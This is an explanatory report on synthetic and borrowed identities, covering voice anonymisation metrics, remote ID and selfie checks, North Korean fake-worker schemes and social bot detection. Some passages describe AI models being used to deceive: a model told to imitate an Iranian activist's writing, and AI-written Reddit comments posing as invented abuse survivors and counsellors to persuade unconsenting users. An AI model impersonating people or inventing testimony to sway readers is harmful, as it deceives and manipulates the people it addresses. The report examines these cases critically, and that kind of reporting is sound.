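A bank would usually be worse off than these attackers, because it doesn't know which tool a caller is using and may not have much time. *LiveAnon* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that disguises speech during a conversation, with a built-in delay of half a second. Under the 2024 rules, the EER was 48.8%, close to guessing, for an attacker whose software had learned only from ordinary speech, and 32.3% for one trained on LiveAnon's own output.

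### The 2026 contest

*The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues) sets a harder test. One track covers English, and the other requires a single system to handle English, French, German and Spanish. The official attacker is a network trained first on 94,000 hours of ordinary speech, then on about 9,000 hours of converted speech, and finally on the output of the system under attack. Contestants must reach an EER of at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, and the organisers rank qualifiers at each level by how well their systems preserve words and emotions.

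Kim and colleagues measured an EER of 18.0% for LiveAnon under the 2026 rules, down from 32.3%, although the system had not changed. The EER of the strongest English baseline fell similarly, from 34.3% to 21.3%. The better-trained attacker probably explains most of both drops, but the new rules also add pairs of speakers of different sexes, who may be easier to tell apart.

The multilingual baselines show that a speaker's identity survives in pitch, loudness and timing. One baseline transcribes the speech and reads the text out in a new voice, but copies these features from the original. The attacker's EER, averaged over the four languages, is only 11.8%. A second version discards the original features and generates new ones from the text, which raises the EER to 40.5%. The remaining baseline hardly protects anyone, since the attacker's EER on its output is 2.4%, lower than the 5.5% for undisguised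 speech.

Other experiments support the same explanation. Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi (2025), in *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems*, built attacks from the timing of speech. Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues, in *The influence of non-timbral cues in voice anonymisation and evaluation*, converted more than a million recordings to randomly chosen voices but kept the original speakers' names as labels. A network trained on these recordings had to identify speakers by what conversion leaves behind, such as rhythm, accent and style. Using this network as the attacker, they calculated that the usual test had overstated the EER of the best 2024 baseline by 32% in relative terms. So if the man behind Marsh bought a new voice, the way he talks could still identify him.

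Discarding the original delivery makes the words harder to recognise. Speech-recognition software got 22% of words wrong in the multilingual baseline that did this, compared with 6% in the original recordings. T24, one of the top-performing entries in 2026, seems to avoid most of that increase in errors. It transcribes the speech, picks a reference recording with a similar emotion from a bank of other voices, and synthesises the text in that voice. Zheng, Hua and Miao (2026), in *Restorable Multilingual Voice Anonymization via Audio Watermarking*, rebuilt T24 and measured an average EER of about 40%, with 8.5% of words wrong. In English the EER was only about 31%, so an average over languages can overstate how well a system will work for people who use it mostly in one language.

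### What the equal error rate leaves out

Privacy researchers want a high EER and fraud teams want a low one, but the figure is incomplete for both. Šterns, Bäckstrom and colleagues point out in *Linkage-Based Adversarial Framework for Voice Privacy Evaluation* that an EER describes the outcome of one attacker, one dataset and one disguise. The same disguise can therefore have different EERs, as LiveAnon's two scores illustrate. A badly trained attacker makes any disguise look strong. In the worst case identified in *The risks and detection of overestimated privacy protection in voice anonymisation* (Panariello, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), the published result overstated performance by 74% in relative terms.

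The EER also gives both kinds of error equal weight, but a real attacker may care much more about one. Imagine two tools, each with an EER of 40%. One disguises all voices about equally well, while the other hides 95 people in 100 very well but leaves five with an obvious peculiarity. An attacker who names a speaker only when he is almost certain would learn little from speech disguised by the first tool but could identify those five users of the second. *VoxGuard* (2025) therefore recommends measuring how many speakers an attacker can identify while making very few false identifications. Its experiments found that attackers with similar EERs could differ greatly on this measure, and that simple attacks recovered gender and accent almost perfectly from anonymised speech.

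A watchlist search is better measured by how often the right person appears near the top of the ranked list. *Evaluating Identity Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems* (Seo, Aulov and colleagues, 2025) tested five real-time disguise systems at NIST this way, using recordings of 223 Americans. The EER was about 4% without disguise and between 29% and 51% with it. Two systems, VOXLET and a baseline, had similar EERs of roughly 35%, but the right speaker ranked first in 12% of searches with VOXLET and only 3% with the baseline. With VOXLET, the right speaker was among the top 50 candidates in 45% of searches, so a fraud team with enough staff could still find many of these callers.

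In *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure*, Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues found a far larger gap between two systems from the 2024 contest. Both had an EER of about 41%, but the attacker's software ranked the right person first among 40 candidates 4.6% of the time for the first system and 69.4% for the second. Guessing would succeed 2.5% of the time. A faulty test partly explains this contrast. The researchers suspect that the second system had left the reference recordings in the speakers' own voices. If so, the official attacker did badly because it was comparing disguised speech with effectively undisguised speech. The researchers' own test removed that mismatch by mixing the two sets of recordings. The NIST results are better evidence that the EER itself can mislead.

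### An artificial voice that comes back

So far the man behind Marsh has only wanted to avoid his old record. If the bank uses voice to protect accounts, he also has to sound like Marsh every time he calls. If his disguised voice changed from call to call, the bank would lock him out.

Seo and colleagues also tested whether artificial voices stay consistent. The baseline gave each person a fixed artificial voice, and the software recognised these voices across recordings with an EER of 1.1% to 1.4%, compared with roughly 4% for the same people's natural voices. If Marsh's inventor enrolled such a voice, an ordinary speaker check would probably accept it as reliably as it accepts Novak's, unless the system tested for synthetic speech. The bank would correctly conclude that the same voice had returned, even though that voice belongs to no real person.

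One person can use the same tool to voice several invented customers. Each system in the experiment could make eight artificial voices per person, and the researchers compared two of them. The software told the baseline's two voices apart with an EER of 1.2% to 1.4%, so one man could give Marsh and a second invented customer clearly different voices. The other four systems were less suitable for this because their voices varied between recordings, with EERs from about 6% to 44% in the consistency test. The software also couldn't distinguish VOXLET's two voices for the same person.

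A bank could exploit such weaknesses by searching for the same voice under several customers' names, much as a lender looks for shared addresses. The search might catch a fraudster who used VOXLET's overlapping voices, but probably not one who used the baseline's separate voices. It would also produce many false alarms, because the number of pairs to compare grows roughly with the square of the number of customers.

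### Detectors with nothing to compare

Some methods for detecting cloned speech depend on knowing how the claimed speaker really sounds. The method in *Deepfake audio detection by speaker verification* (Pianese, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2022) turns genuine recordings of that person into vectors. It then compares a suspicious recording with either the average of those vectors or the most similar one, and labels the recording fake if the similarity is too low. The software learns only from real speech, so it doesn't need examples from each new cloning tool.

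In their experiments, the best version of this method had an EER of 15% on a collection of real and fake recordings of 54 people, gathered from public sources. Three detectors trained on examples of fakes had EERs between 33% and 53% on the same collection, even though two of them had scored 3% or less on a test set closely related to their training data. These figures are from 2022 and don't describe today's detectors, but they show how much a detector's accuracy can depend on the fakes in its training data.

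A reference-based detector could protect Maria Novak, since her bank or her family can supply genuine recordings, but Daniel Marsh is invented, so no genuine recording of him exists. The bank could compare his next call with his enrollment recording, but they will match because his inventor uses the same tool to make both. A search for public recordings would find only those the inventor had posted, if any.

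A reference-free detector examines the recording alone for traces of editing or synthesis, so it could flag Marsh's first call, before the bank has any record of his voice. Zheng and colleagues cite one such detector that distinguished pitch-scaled voices from natural ones with an average accuracy of 96%. A bank that relies on one has to keep testing it against new voice tools. Even a correct alarm shows only that a machine produced or altered the sound, not who is speaking or whether the customer exists. If Marsh's inventor isn't on any watchlist, he can also avoid the alarm by using his own voice, just as he can use his own face.

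### Honest reasons to hide a voice

An altered voice is also weak evidence of fraud, because many honest people have reasons to disguise theirs. A whistleblower may want to describe a crime on the radio without letting her employer recognise her. Kim and colleagues mention that disguising voices in real time could protect privacy in medical conversations, legal communications, call centres and voice assistants. Recordings can also reveal a speaker's health, age or origin, and criminals can use them to clone the voice.

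Disguising a voice well no longer requires a specialised tool. *Your Voice Cloning System is Secretly a Voice Anonymizer* (2026) repurposes an existing voice-cloning model, without retraining it, to anonymise speech in seven languages. A bank can reasonably ask a customer to speak undisguised before moving her money, or offer her another way to log in. Treating every disguised caller as a criminal would be much harder to justify.

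Some organisations, such as a university that shares anonymised interviews with other researchers, need both anonymity and a way to trace misuse. For these cases, the watermarking system by Zheng, Hua and Miao hides a compressed version of the speaker's original vector in the disguised recording. The system records only whether each of the vector's 192 numbers is positive or negative, which gives 192 bits. It then divides the recording into 12 parts and hides 16 bits in each as a faint watermark. A trusted authority can extract the bits and compare them with reference recordings of known speakers.

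In undamaged recordings, the authority recovered all 192 bits about 99% of the time and matched speakers with an EER of just under 1%. Stretching or compressing the recording in time severely disrupted recovery, which gives anyone who wants to remove the watermark an easy way to try. The researchers used a publicly available decoder, so anyone with recordings of the speaker could identify her as the authority does. A real service would have to keep its decoder secret, and a whistleblower would have to trust whoever held it.

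## Generated faces and false papers in remote sign-up and hiring

Banks often open accounts, and employers often hire staff, without meeting the applicant. The applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and software decides whether to accept them. The man behind Daniel Marsh is at a disadvantage because no state has issued Marsh a driving licence, but he can forge one and choose whose face goes on it.

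### Two pictures of one invented man

Remote checks generally have three parts, according to Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*. One program examines the document for signs of forgery. Another compares the face on the document with the selfie. A third, the liveness check, looks for signs that the camera captured a mask or a printed photo instead of a living person.

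Comparing the faces protects Maria Novak if somebody steals her licence. The licence is genuine, but it carries her photo, so the thief has to look like her.

The person who invented Marsh supplies both the licence photo and the selfie. He can put his own photo on a forged licence and then take an ordinary selfie, or he can generate a face and use it for both. Either way, the software correctly reports a match, because both pictures show the same face. The match links the selfie to the document, but only the check on the document can link it to a person in the state's records.

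It is no longer very hard to generate several pictures of the same non-existent person. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes a research system that keeps scammers busy by posing as their victim. Each invented victim had four selfies in different poses, all recognisably of the same person and, as far as reviewers could tell, unlike anybody real.

Better face matching would not help either, because a better system would match Marsh's two pictures more reliably. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested 16 matching systems in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, and 10 met all its minimum thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.

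### How good a forgery has to be

The illegal website OnlyFake sold images of fake passports and driving licences for about 15 dollars each. Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 of them, according to Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra (2026), in *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*. The site advertised its use of AI, but it is uncertain how much AI contributed. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, suspects that OnlyFake mostly filled in ready-made templates. Samples from a similar service, VerifTools, contained traces of ordinary image-editing software.

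Vinogradov also asked publicly available image generators to produce documents, and examined the results as a forensic expert would. The images imitated the general look of a document but not the fine textures left by particular inks, plastics and printing methods. He concluded that people may be overestimating the danger of AI forgeries. This was one expert's judgement of selected examples, published most of a year ago, and image generators may have improved since.

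His conclusion also depends on who inspects the document. An examiner with the card in hand can tilt it, feel it and put it under ultraviolet light. When a bank receives only a phone photo, blur, uneven lighting and compression can hide signs of forgery. A forger who only has to fool the bank's software can therefore leave out much of what Vinogradov looked for. Das and colleagues tested publicly available detection models on synthetic identity cards unlike any in the models' training data. Even the strongest models accepted more than a quarter of the fakes at settings meant to favour security.

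Commercial systems can do better, but they vary widely. FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2025), an industry standard for testing them, defines one error rate for the share of fraudulent documents a system accepts and another for the share of genuine ones it rejects. DHS measured both for seven systems, using identity documents from Maryland and California and fakes supplied with the help of a government forensic laboratory. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five accepted too many fakes to meet the department's minimum threshold, and four rejected too many genuine documents. The department did not name the companies, but two have since identified themselves.

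| System | Genuine documents rejected | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Microblink | 3.15% | 0.88% |
| Incode | 0.6% | 13.79% |
| An unnamed system | over 97% | over 10% |

Microblink published the results in the first row itself, and the second row comes from Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. The system in the last row accepted fakes more than three times as often as genuine documents. By comparison, NIST's proofing rules allow a scanner to pass up to one fake in ten.

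DHS had run an earlier test of document checks but withheld the detailed error rates to avoid helping fraudsters. Arun Vemury, who works on these tests at the department, described the error rates only as "quite large", according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*. The results also depended on the type of document, the state that issued it and the phone that took the picture. A fraudster who can choose all three has an advantage over the average attacker in a test.

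Someone who invents people has a further advantage, because he can try again after a rejection. A thief who wants Novak's account has one target, and a failed attempt may alert her. If the bank rejects Marsh, his inventor can apply as somebody else. If a system accepts 13.79% of fakes, ten independent attempts give him a 77% chance of getting at least one person through (1 − 0.8621<sup>10</sup>). If it accepts 0.88%, his chance is about 8%. Real attempts are not quite independent, since forgeries made from one template tend to pass or fail together, but a low false-acceptance rate still matters more when the attacker can keep changing his name.

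### What the issuer can confirm

A forger can copy the look of a passport more easily than the digital signature on its chip. The issuing state stores the holder's name, date of birth and photo on the chip and signs them with its private key. A bank's app can read the chip through a suitable phone and check the signature. If anyone has altered the name or the photo, the check fails.

Marsh's inventor doesn't have the state's key, so he can't produce a valid signature for Marsh. He could get hold of a real person's passport, but its signed photo shows that person's face, so he would have to imitate it. Because of the signature, he has to impersonate a real person instead of inventing one, and face comparison and liveness checks are much better suited to catching impersonators.

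Das and colleagues note that many remote services cannot read passport chips, and that a fraudster may relay messages between the service and a genuine chip held elsewhere. The chip's signature also depends on the passport office. If an official there accepted a false birth certificate, the state would sign the false identity. Das and colleagues consider failures at issuance rare but potentially far-reaching, because every later check inherits the error.

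If a document has no readable chip, the bank can still check it with the issuer. Marsh's licence would fail that check, as would his borrowed Social Security number. But if the issuer checks only the number, name and date of birth, the photo remains unchecked, and at least one North Korean worker exploited this, as described below.

### Fake faces and fake cameras

A fraudster can deceive a selfie check in two places. In a presentation attack, he shows a real camera something false, such as a mask or a screen. In an injection attack, he bypasses the camera and feeds prepared images or video straight into the software. A liveness detector that looks for the edge of a mask or the glare of a screen may find nothing wrong with an injected file, because the fraudster used neither.

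To detect injection, a service can ask for video and check whether movement and depth stay consistent from frame to frame. It can also try to confirm that the pictures came from the phone's own camera. A good score in a test with masks and photos is weak evidence that either defence works, so a buyer needs separate test results for injection.

Liveness checks also turn away honest people. Howard and colleagues photographed 634 paid volunteers with three models of phone and ran the pictures through nine commercial systems. All the volunteers were genuine, so any rejection was an error. The vendors had tuned their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users, and the researchers counted a system as adequate if it rejected fewer than 3% on each phone. In office lighting, with staff guiding the volunteers, seven of the nine were adequate. When volunteers followed on-screen instructions by themselves,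 only four were, and in dim light only one was. In the worst case, a system that rejected nobody in office light rejected 66% of people using an iPhone in the dark.

The experiment did not measure how many fakes the nine systems would catch. It still matters for security, because a bank that is losing honest customers will be tempted to make the check more lenient. In the DHS rally, liveness detectors again differed widely, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

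A liveness check would still admit Marsh's inventor if he used his own face, but he has only one, and each time he reuses it, the bank gets another chance to find the duplicate. With generated faces, he could open a hundred accounts that show a hundred different people. Blocking generated faces therefore makes large numbers of invented customers easier to find, though it doesn't prove that a given customer exists.

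### Detectors that learned from face swaps

To block generated faces, a bank needs a detector that recognises them, but much of the research on fake video has concerned face swaps, which replace part of a real recording. A detector can look for the seam, or for small mismatches between the altered face and its surroundings. A wholly generated video isn't built on a real recording, so it may lack those clues.

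Researchers usually score detectors by AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of fakes caught against the share of real recordings wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real recording. Suppose three fakes score 90, 60 and 40, and two real recordings score 50 and 20. The fake scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

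In *CYBORG*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2021) tested two versions of a leading face-swap detector. It worked on two standard collections of fakes, with AUCs of 0.957 and 0.920. On 100,000 photos of real faces and 600,000 faces from six image generators, the AUCs fell to 0.385 and 0.373. Scores below 0.5 mean that the detector tended to rate the generated faces as less suspicious than the real ones. Reversing its verdicts would have raised the AUCs only to about 0.62 and 0.63. Some of the drop may have occurred because the first test used video and the second used still portraits.

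In *SynthForensics*, Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues (2026) designed a fairer comparison with newer fakes. They wrote detailed descriptions of 1,363 real videos of people. Eight freely available video generators then made a new video from each description, and seven of them also made a second version from the description and a frame of the real video. Because each fake resembled a real video in its scene and action, a detector could not succeed just by noticing different subjects in the real and fake videos. Reviewers checked all 20,445 generated videos and had the poor ones redone.

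The researchers then tested 12 face detectors without retraining them. All had AUCs of at least 0.98 on FaceForensics++, an older collection of face swaps and similar manipulations. On the generated videos, their AUCs fell by an average of 0.27, to between 0.45 and 0.87. Three other detectors, designed for synthetic video in general, did no better, with AUCs from 0.41 to 0.71 across three sets of test videos. Heavy compression, which can occur when someone uploads a video, reduced the average AUC of all 15 detectors from 0.68 to 0.45.

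Nearly half of the videos began with a picture of a real person, so those fakes would suit an impersonator better than someone inventing a person. The collection also leaves out the best-known commercial generators. Because the reviewers insisted on quality, its fakes are probably harder to detect than the average one a bank receives, but a bank should perhaps worry more about careful forgers than average ones.

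Leotta and colleagues retrained nine detectors on part of their collection, and the detectors improved a great deal. The table shows AUCs for four of the nine.

| Detector | Older fakes, before | Generated videos, before | Generated videos, after | Older fakes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTCN | 0.997 | 0.448 | 0.984 | 0.571 |
| AltFreezing | 0.986 | 0.561 | 0.991 | 0.655 |
| UCF | 0.995 | 0.754 | 0.968 | 0.926 |
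| DFD-FCG | 0.996 | 0.866 | 0.928 | 0.994 |

After retraining, FTCN could recognise generated people but had almost lost its ability to recognise the older fakes. The researchers deliberately used a plain retraining method that did nothing to preserve earlier abilities, so a vendor could probably avoid some of this loss. The vendor could also run two detectors side by side, but this would produce more false alarms.

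In a final experiment, the researchers trained the nine detectors from scratch on videos from four of the generators and tested them on videos from the other four. Seven detectors had AUCs of 0.88 or more, so what a detector learns from some recent generators can carry over to others. It carried over poorly to face swaps, on which all but one of the detectors had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.65. A single accuracy figure from a vendor therefore means little unless the vendor also says which kinds of fake it covers.

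### What people can see

Recruiters and bank staff may be unable to spot a generated face by eye. In *A Study of the Human Perception of Synthetic Faces*, Shen, RichardWebster and colleagues (2021) showed 176 people pairs of portraits, one real and one synthetic, and asked which was which. The participants' answers over 1,000 pairs were no better than guesses.

Boyd and colleagues repeated the experiment with 363 new participants. The one change to the task was that people had to mark the parts of the picture that supported their answer. Accuracy rose to 69.2%. Marking the picture forced people to spend more time on it, which may explain the improvement. They were still wrong about three times in ten, even though they could compare the fake face with a real one and knew that one of the two was fake.

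Newer videos are even harder to judge. In the study by Leotta and colleagues, 118 people compared pairs of videos and said which, if either, could be fake. When a generated video appeared beside a real one, they flagged the generated one only 40% of the time. They had some sense of the difference, rating the generated video more realistic in just 24% of these comparisons. These figures are rough because only 10 of the 110 pairs included real footage. A recruiter in an ordinary video interview has a harder job, because they see only one candidate and usually have no reason to suspect anything.

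### Invented developers and borrowed ones

North Korea earns foreign currency by placing software developers in remote jobs abroad under false identities. Employers who pay them may be breaking United Nations, US or British sanctions without knowing it. Some cases involve invented people and others involve impersonation of real ones, and the same worker may switch between the two from one job application to the next.

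The clearest case of invention is one that GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, reported in February 2026. A North Korean team was using a largely automated system to invent developers. The system gathered photos from social media and AI image generators, altered the faces, and put them on fake passports from VerifTools, which US authorities disrupted in August 2025. It then opened email and professional networking accounts for each persona. By September 2024 the team controlled 135 personas, most supposedly living in Serbia and the rest elsewhere in Eastern Europe or in Southeast Asia. The team also used the personas to review and recommend one another.

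The team submitted the fake passports to networking sites to get its personas verified, and recorded the results. Just over 40% of attempts succeeded. That rate would discourage a thief who needed one particular account, but this team could create more personas than it needed. Its members used the personas to gain access to at least 48 private collections of code. GitLab suspects the number of personas grew later, because work on the system intensified after September 2024.

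GitLab also described a man who ran at least 21 personas by himself. His case is different because he based them on real people. For five of his eight US personas, he put his own photo on images of stolen identity documents and left the other details unchanged. If an employer had asked the issuer to check only the name, number and birthday, the issuer would have confirmed them. His selfie would also have matched the document, since the photo on it was his. To catch him, an employer would have needed the issuer to compare that photo with the one on file.

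Prosecutors have mostly described cases of impersonation. In April 2026 a federal court sentenced two New Jersey men to 108 and 92 months in prison for helping overseas workers get jobs at more than 100 US companies, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The workers used the identities of at least 80 real Americans and earned more than $5 million for North Korea. The two men and other helpers kept the companies' laptops in US homes so the workers could use them remotely and appear to be in the country.

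A check on whether those 80 people existed would have found nothing wrong. The companies failed to establish that the applicant was the person named, which a selfie and a genuine document can help to show. In the 135-persona case, the selfie check would have added little without a better check on the passport. Employers who treat both cases as "fake workers" may therefore buy the wrong defence.

Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, has tracked more than 130 people involved in such schemes, who went through over 6,500 job interviews at 500 companies. One, whom Okta calls JJ, invented and dropped several personas in two years. The personas' online accounts were used only to find work and showed no sign of a private life. In September 2025 he instead took the name of a real professional and presented the man's LinkedIn profile as his own. The man's former employer could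 truthfully have told a recruiter that someone of that name had worked there.

Okta's second example, EM, used the identity of a real man who had posted a picture of himself holding his identity document. EM presented an almost identical document with a different photo and signature. EM's online profiles showed several other faces, at least two of them probably generated by AI, and none resembled the one on the document he presented. A company hired him and welcomed him in a public post, with a picture that Okta's researchers thought was even more obviously artificial.

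### Links between accounts

Comparing EM's pictures with one another would have raised doubts that no single picture did. Other parts of his story were also inconsistent. One of his phone numbers was registered far from where he said he lived. His page on GitHub, another site for hosting code, showed work going back to 2011, but the site's own records showed that he had created the project in December 2024. The 2024 date is better evidence because the site records when a project begins, while a user can supply the date attached to a piece of code. An issuer's record is better than a credit file for the same reason.

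Links between supposedly separate people can be even more revealing. Researchers at Group-IB, a security company, traced an email address published by GitLab to a GitHub account whose owner had looked for work in October 2023 as a developer from Buenos Aires and in May 2024 as a man from Texas. Other accounts had edited the same files, and several supposedly independent developers showed nearly identical projects under different names. One archive contained a fake California driving licence, and its photo matched pictures elsewhere in the collection. Each profile might have passed an interview on its own, but together they looked as if a group was reusing one stock of work samples for new identities.

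Physical things are harder to invent than profiles. Workers using false names still need an address where the employer can send a laptop and a way to receive their pay. In October 2024, federal agents investigating the New Jersey men's scheme searched eight places and found more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices. Companies with no employees had collected millions of dollars in wages through accounts that the two men controlled. GitLab found the financial records of a separate eight-man group that it believes worked from Beijing. The records listed earnings of 1.64 million dollars between early 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, and receipts showed the money moving from online payment services into Chinese banks.

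A single employer usually sees only one laptop and one bank account, so it cannot tell that the same address has received equipment from a dozen other companies. Platforms, payment firms and delivery services are better placed to notice, as are investigators who can combine their records. The employer can still compare what it knows about one person. Okta recommends checking a candidate's stated location against the delivery address, the bank account, the hours worked and the internet connection. For references, it advises calling the former employer's main switchboard and asking for something that isn't on a public profile, such as the name of the candidate's last manager.

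GitLab infers from one man's preferences that checks on a computer's location may hinder the workers more than identity checks do. The man, who photographed himself in central Moscow, was looking for people in the United States and Britain to keep laptops for him. He was content with helpers who would do only that, without lending their names or attending meetings. This is weak evidence, but it fits a 40% success rate with fake passports.

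Nobody knows how many of these schemes go undetected, so the known cases don't show that links expose most of them. GitLab learned about the 135 personas because the team behind them accidentally uploaded its own database, along with the key needed to read parts of it. The man in Moscow left location data in his photos. More careful workers may never appear in reports like these.

Links also have innocent explanations. Couples and flatmates share addresses, and developers often use services that hide their location. Group-IB advises employers to pay salaries only into ordinary bank accounts in the worker's name, which would shut out some honest foreign contractors who rely on online payment services. GitLab published more than 600 email addresses and other clues but warns companies not to use them as a blocklist, because some may belong to people whose accounts the workers stole or bought.

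For jobs with access to sensitive systems, Okta recommends meeting new employees in person to check their documents and hand over their equipment. That would stop a developer in Moscow from collecting a laptop in Chicago himself, but he could still pay someone in Chicago, with a real name and genuine papers, to collect it and pass him the work.

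## Fake people on social media, from simple bots to AI-run groups

Unlike an employer, which has to send a laptop somewhere, a social media platform sends its users nothing, so someone who wants to invent a hundred people may need little more than a hundred email addresses or phone numbers. Most platforms do very little identity proofing when somebody joins, and a login shows only that the same party has returned.

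Some platforms also mark accounts as "verified". Depending on the platform and the date, the badge may mean that staff matched the account to a known public figure, that the holder showed an identity document, or only that somebody paid for a subscription. A paid badge on Daniel Marsh's account would show that the holder has a working credit card, and his inventor already obtained one in his name. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, think that readers may rely more on badges and follower counts as machine-written posts fill their feeds. They also note that thieves can hijack verified accounts.

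Rules against impersonation miss invented people because they usually depend on a complaint from the real person or someone who knows them. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the AI company Anthropic described an operator who gave its model, Claude, about 8,400 posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate his writing. Once he learned of this, the activist could deny having written the messages. Nobody could do the same for Ervin B. Hoskins, an American freelance writer invented by a different, Iran-based operation. The news site Daily Kos, where "Hoskins" posted, has a broader rule for its community section that forbids "Pretending to be someone you're not", according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). That rule covers invented people, but someone still has to notice them, and the posts were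 still up when NPR published its story.

### Automated, invented or coordinated

A social media account can be automated, use an invented identity or be coordinated with other accounts, and any of these can be true without the others. People often call any suspicious account a bot, regardless of which apply.

| Account | Automated | Invented person | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| An openly labelled weather bot | Yes | No | No |
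| A dissident posting alone under a pen name | No | No | No |
| Fans who agree to post a slogan at noon | No | No | Yes |
| A man posting by hand as a nurse who does not exist | No | Yes | No |
| Fifty AI-written characters with one operator | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) describes "cyborgs", accounts that a person and a program run together. A real nurse may ask a chatbot to translate her posts into English, so machine-written text is weak evidence that an account's owner is invented.

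### Judging one account at a time

The first study of how to detect automated accounts on social networks appeared in January 2010, according to Cresci. Most early detectors learned from accounts that people had labelled as human or bot. They identified the features that distinguished the two groups and used them to classify each new account separately.

Automated detection worked well on simple bots. Sellers offered fake followers for as little as 12 dollars per thousand, and these accounts did little except follow the people who had paid for them. A detector that Cresci helped to develop could therefore recognise them from only 19 features. Botometer, a general-purpose detector, uses more than 1,200 features of an account, including its profile, its contacts, and the content, emotional tone and timing of its posts. Its wide scope makes it somewhat less accurate.

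Bot developers responded by making their accounts look more ordinary. The bots that spread from 2016 onwards had many real followers, used stolen names and photos, and mixed a few malicious posts with many harmless ones. In an experiment published in 2017, hundreds of tech-savvy social media users recognised older bots 91% of the time but newer ones only 24%. Twitter had removed 60% of the older bots and 5% of the newer ones. These figures are nearly ten years old, and the newer bots fooled people without today's language models. If a bot uses a generated face instead of a stolen photo, there is also no real person who can complain that their photo was stolen.

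Some detectors compare an account's current behaviour with its past behaviour, as banks do after login. This can reveal a stolen account, but not one that was fake from the start.

### Judging accounts as a group

From about 2012, several research teams stopped asking whether each account looked human and began looking for accounts that were too similar to one another. One method that Cresci describes turns each account's activity into a string of letters. Suppose P stands for an original post, S for sharing someone else's, and R for a reply. If one account's last six actions are PSSRPS and another's are SSRPSR, both contain the five-action sequence SSRPS. A third account, with RPPRRP, matches either of them on at most three actions in the same order, even if the program allows gaps between actions.

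With only six actions, such overlaps often happen by chance. If hundreds of accounts share a very long sequence, chance is an unlikely explanation, so the program labels them as bots. Other methods look for accounts that are active at the same times or form unusually dense networks of followers and shares. Cresci classified more than 230 detectors published since 2010 and found that 2018 was the first year in which new group detectors outnumbered new detectors that judged accounts individually.

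This reasoning assumes that the coincidences are independent. Suppose two strangers happen to share the same link within a minute of each other on one day in a hundred. If each coincidence is independent of the others, the chance that they do so on five given days is 1 in 10 billion (0.01<sup>5</sup>). But two supporters of the same football club may react to every goal within a minute without anyone directing them. Cresci notes that these detectors can classify highly coordinated humans as automated and miss small groups of loosely coordinated bots.

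A group detector can catch accounts that would each pass inspection alone, and it doesn't have to establish whether any of the account holders exist. It mainly addresses what computer scientists call a Sybil attack, in which one party uses many identities to pose as independent parties. On social media, the attack works by distorting readers' sense of what other people think. If nine people judge a claim independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 73% of the time. But if one party runs five of the nine accounts, the majority verdict is that party's opinion.

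### An experiment on people who had not agreed to it

ChangeMyView is a forum on Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. It had 3.8 million members in April 2025, when its moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had been posting AI-written comments there, as Ho (2025) reported. The researchers' accounts posted 1,783 comments over roughly four months, according to The Decoder.

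The researchers wanted to know how well language models could change people's minds in a real discussion. They gave the models the post to answer and, for some comments, a profile of its author. A separate model had guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views from earlier posts. The researchers told the moderators that they had read every comment before it was posted, to make sure it wasn't harmful.

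Some comments came from invented people with dramatic life stories. *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. None of these characters impersonated a particular person. But readers give a survivor's account of abuse more weight than a stranger's opinion because the survivor was there, and this survivor didn't exist. Unlike an argument, which may be just as good whoever makes it, testimony loses its value once the reader learns that the witness was invented.

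On ChangeMyView, people who post a view can award a "delta" to commenters who change or seriously challenge it. The AI comments earned 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports that the researchers found the AI comments three to six times more persuasive than human ones. The average human comment may not be hard to beat, since many people write in a hurry. The posters had also asked for counterarguments, unlike most people scrolling through social media. The moderators complained that the researchers had used several models for different parts of the study, which makes the results harder to interpret.

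It is uncertain how many readers suspected anything. The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers, and Reddit did not know about it until afterwards, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. Some members may have had doubts and kept quiet. When the moderators disclosed the experiment, they felt they had to explain that the forum's rules on comments allowed people to discuss the fake accounts.

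Reddit's software did better than its staff. Its automated spam filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts (62%), hiding their posts from other users, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. That is a respectable rate for accounts whose comments people found persuasive, but the filters may have reacted to a new account's posting habits or internet connection instead of the text. The other 13 accounts were still active when the moderators published their list.

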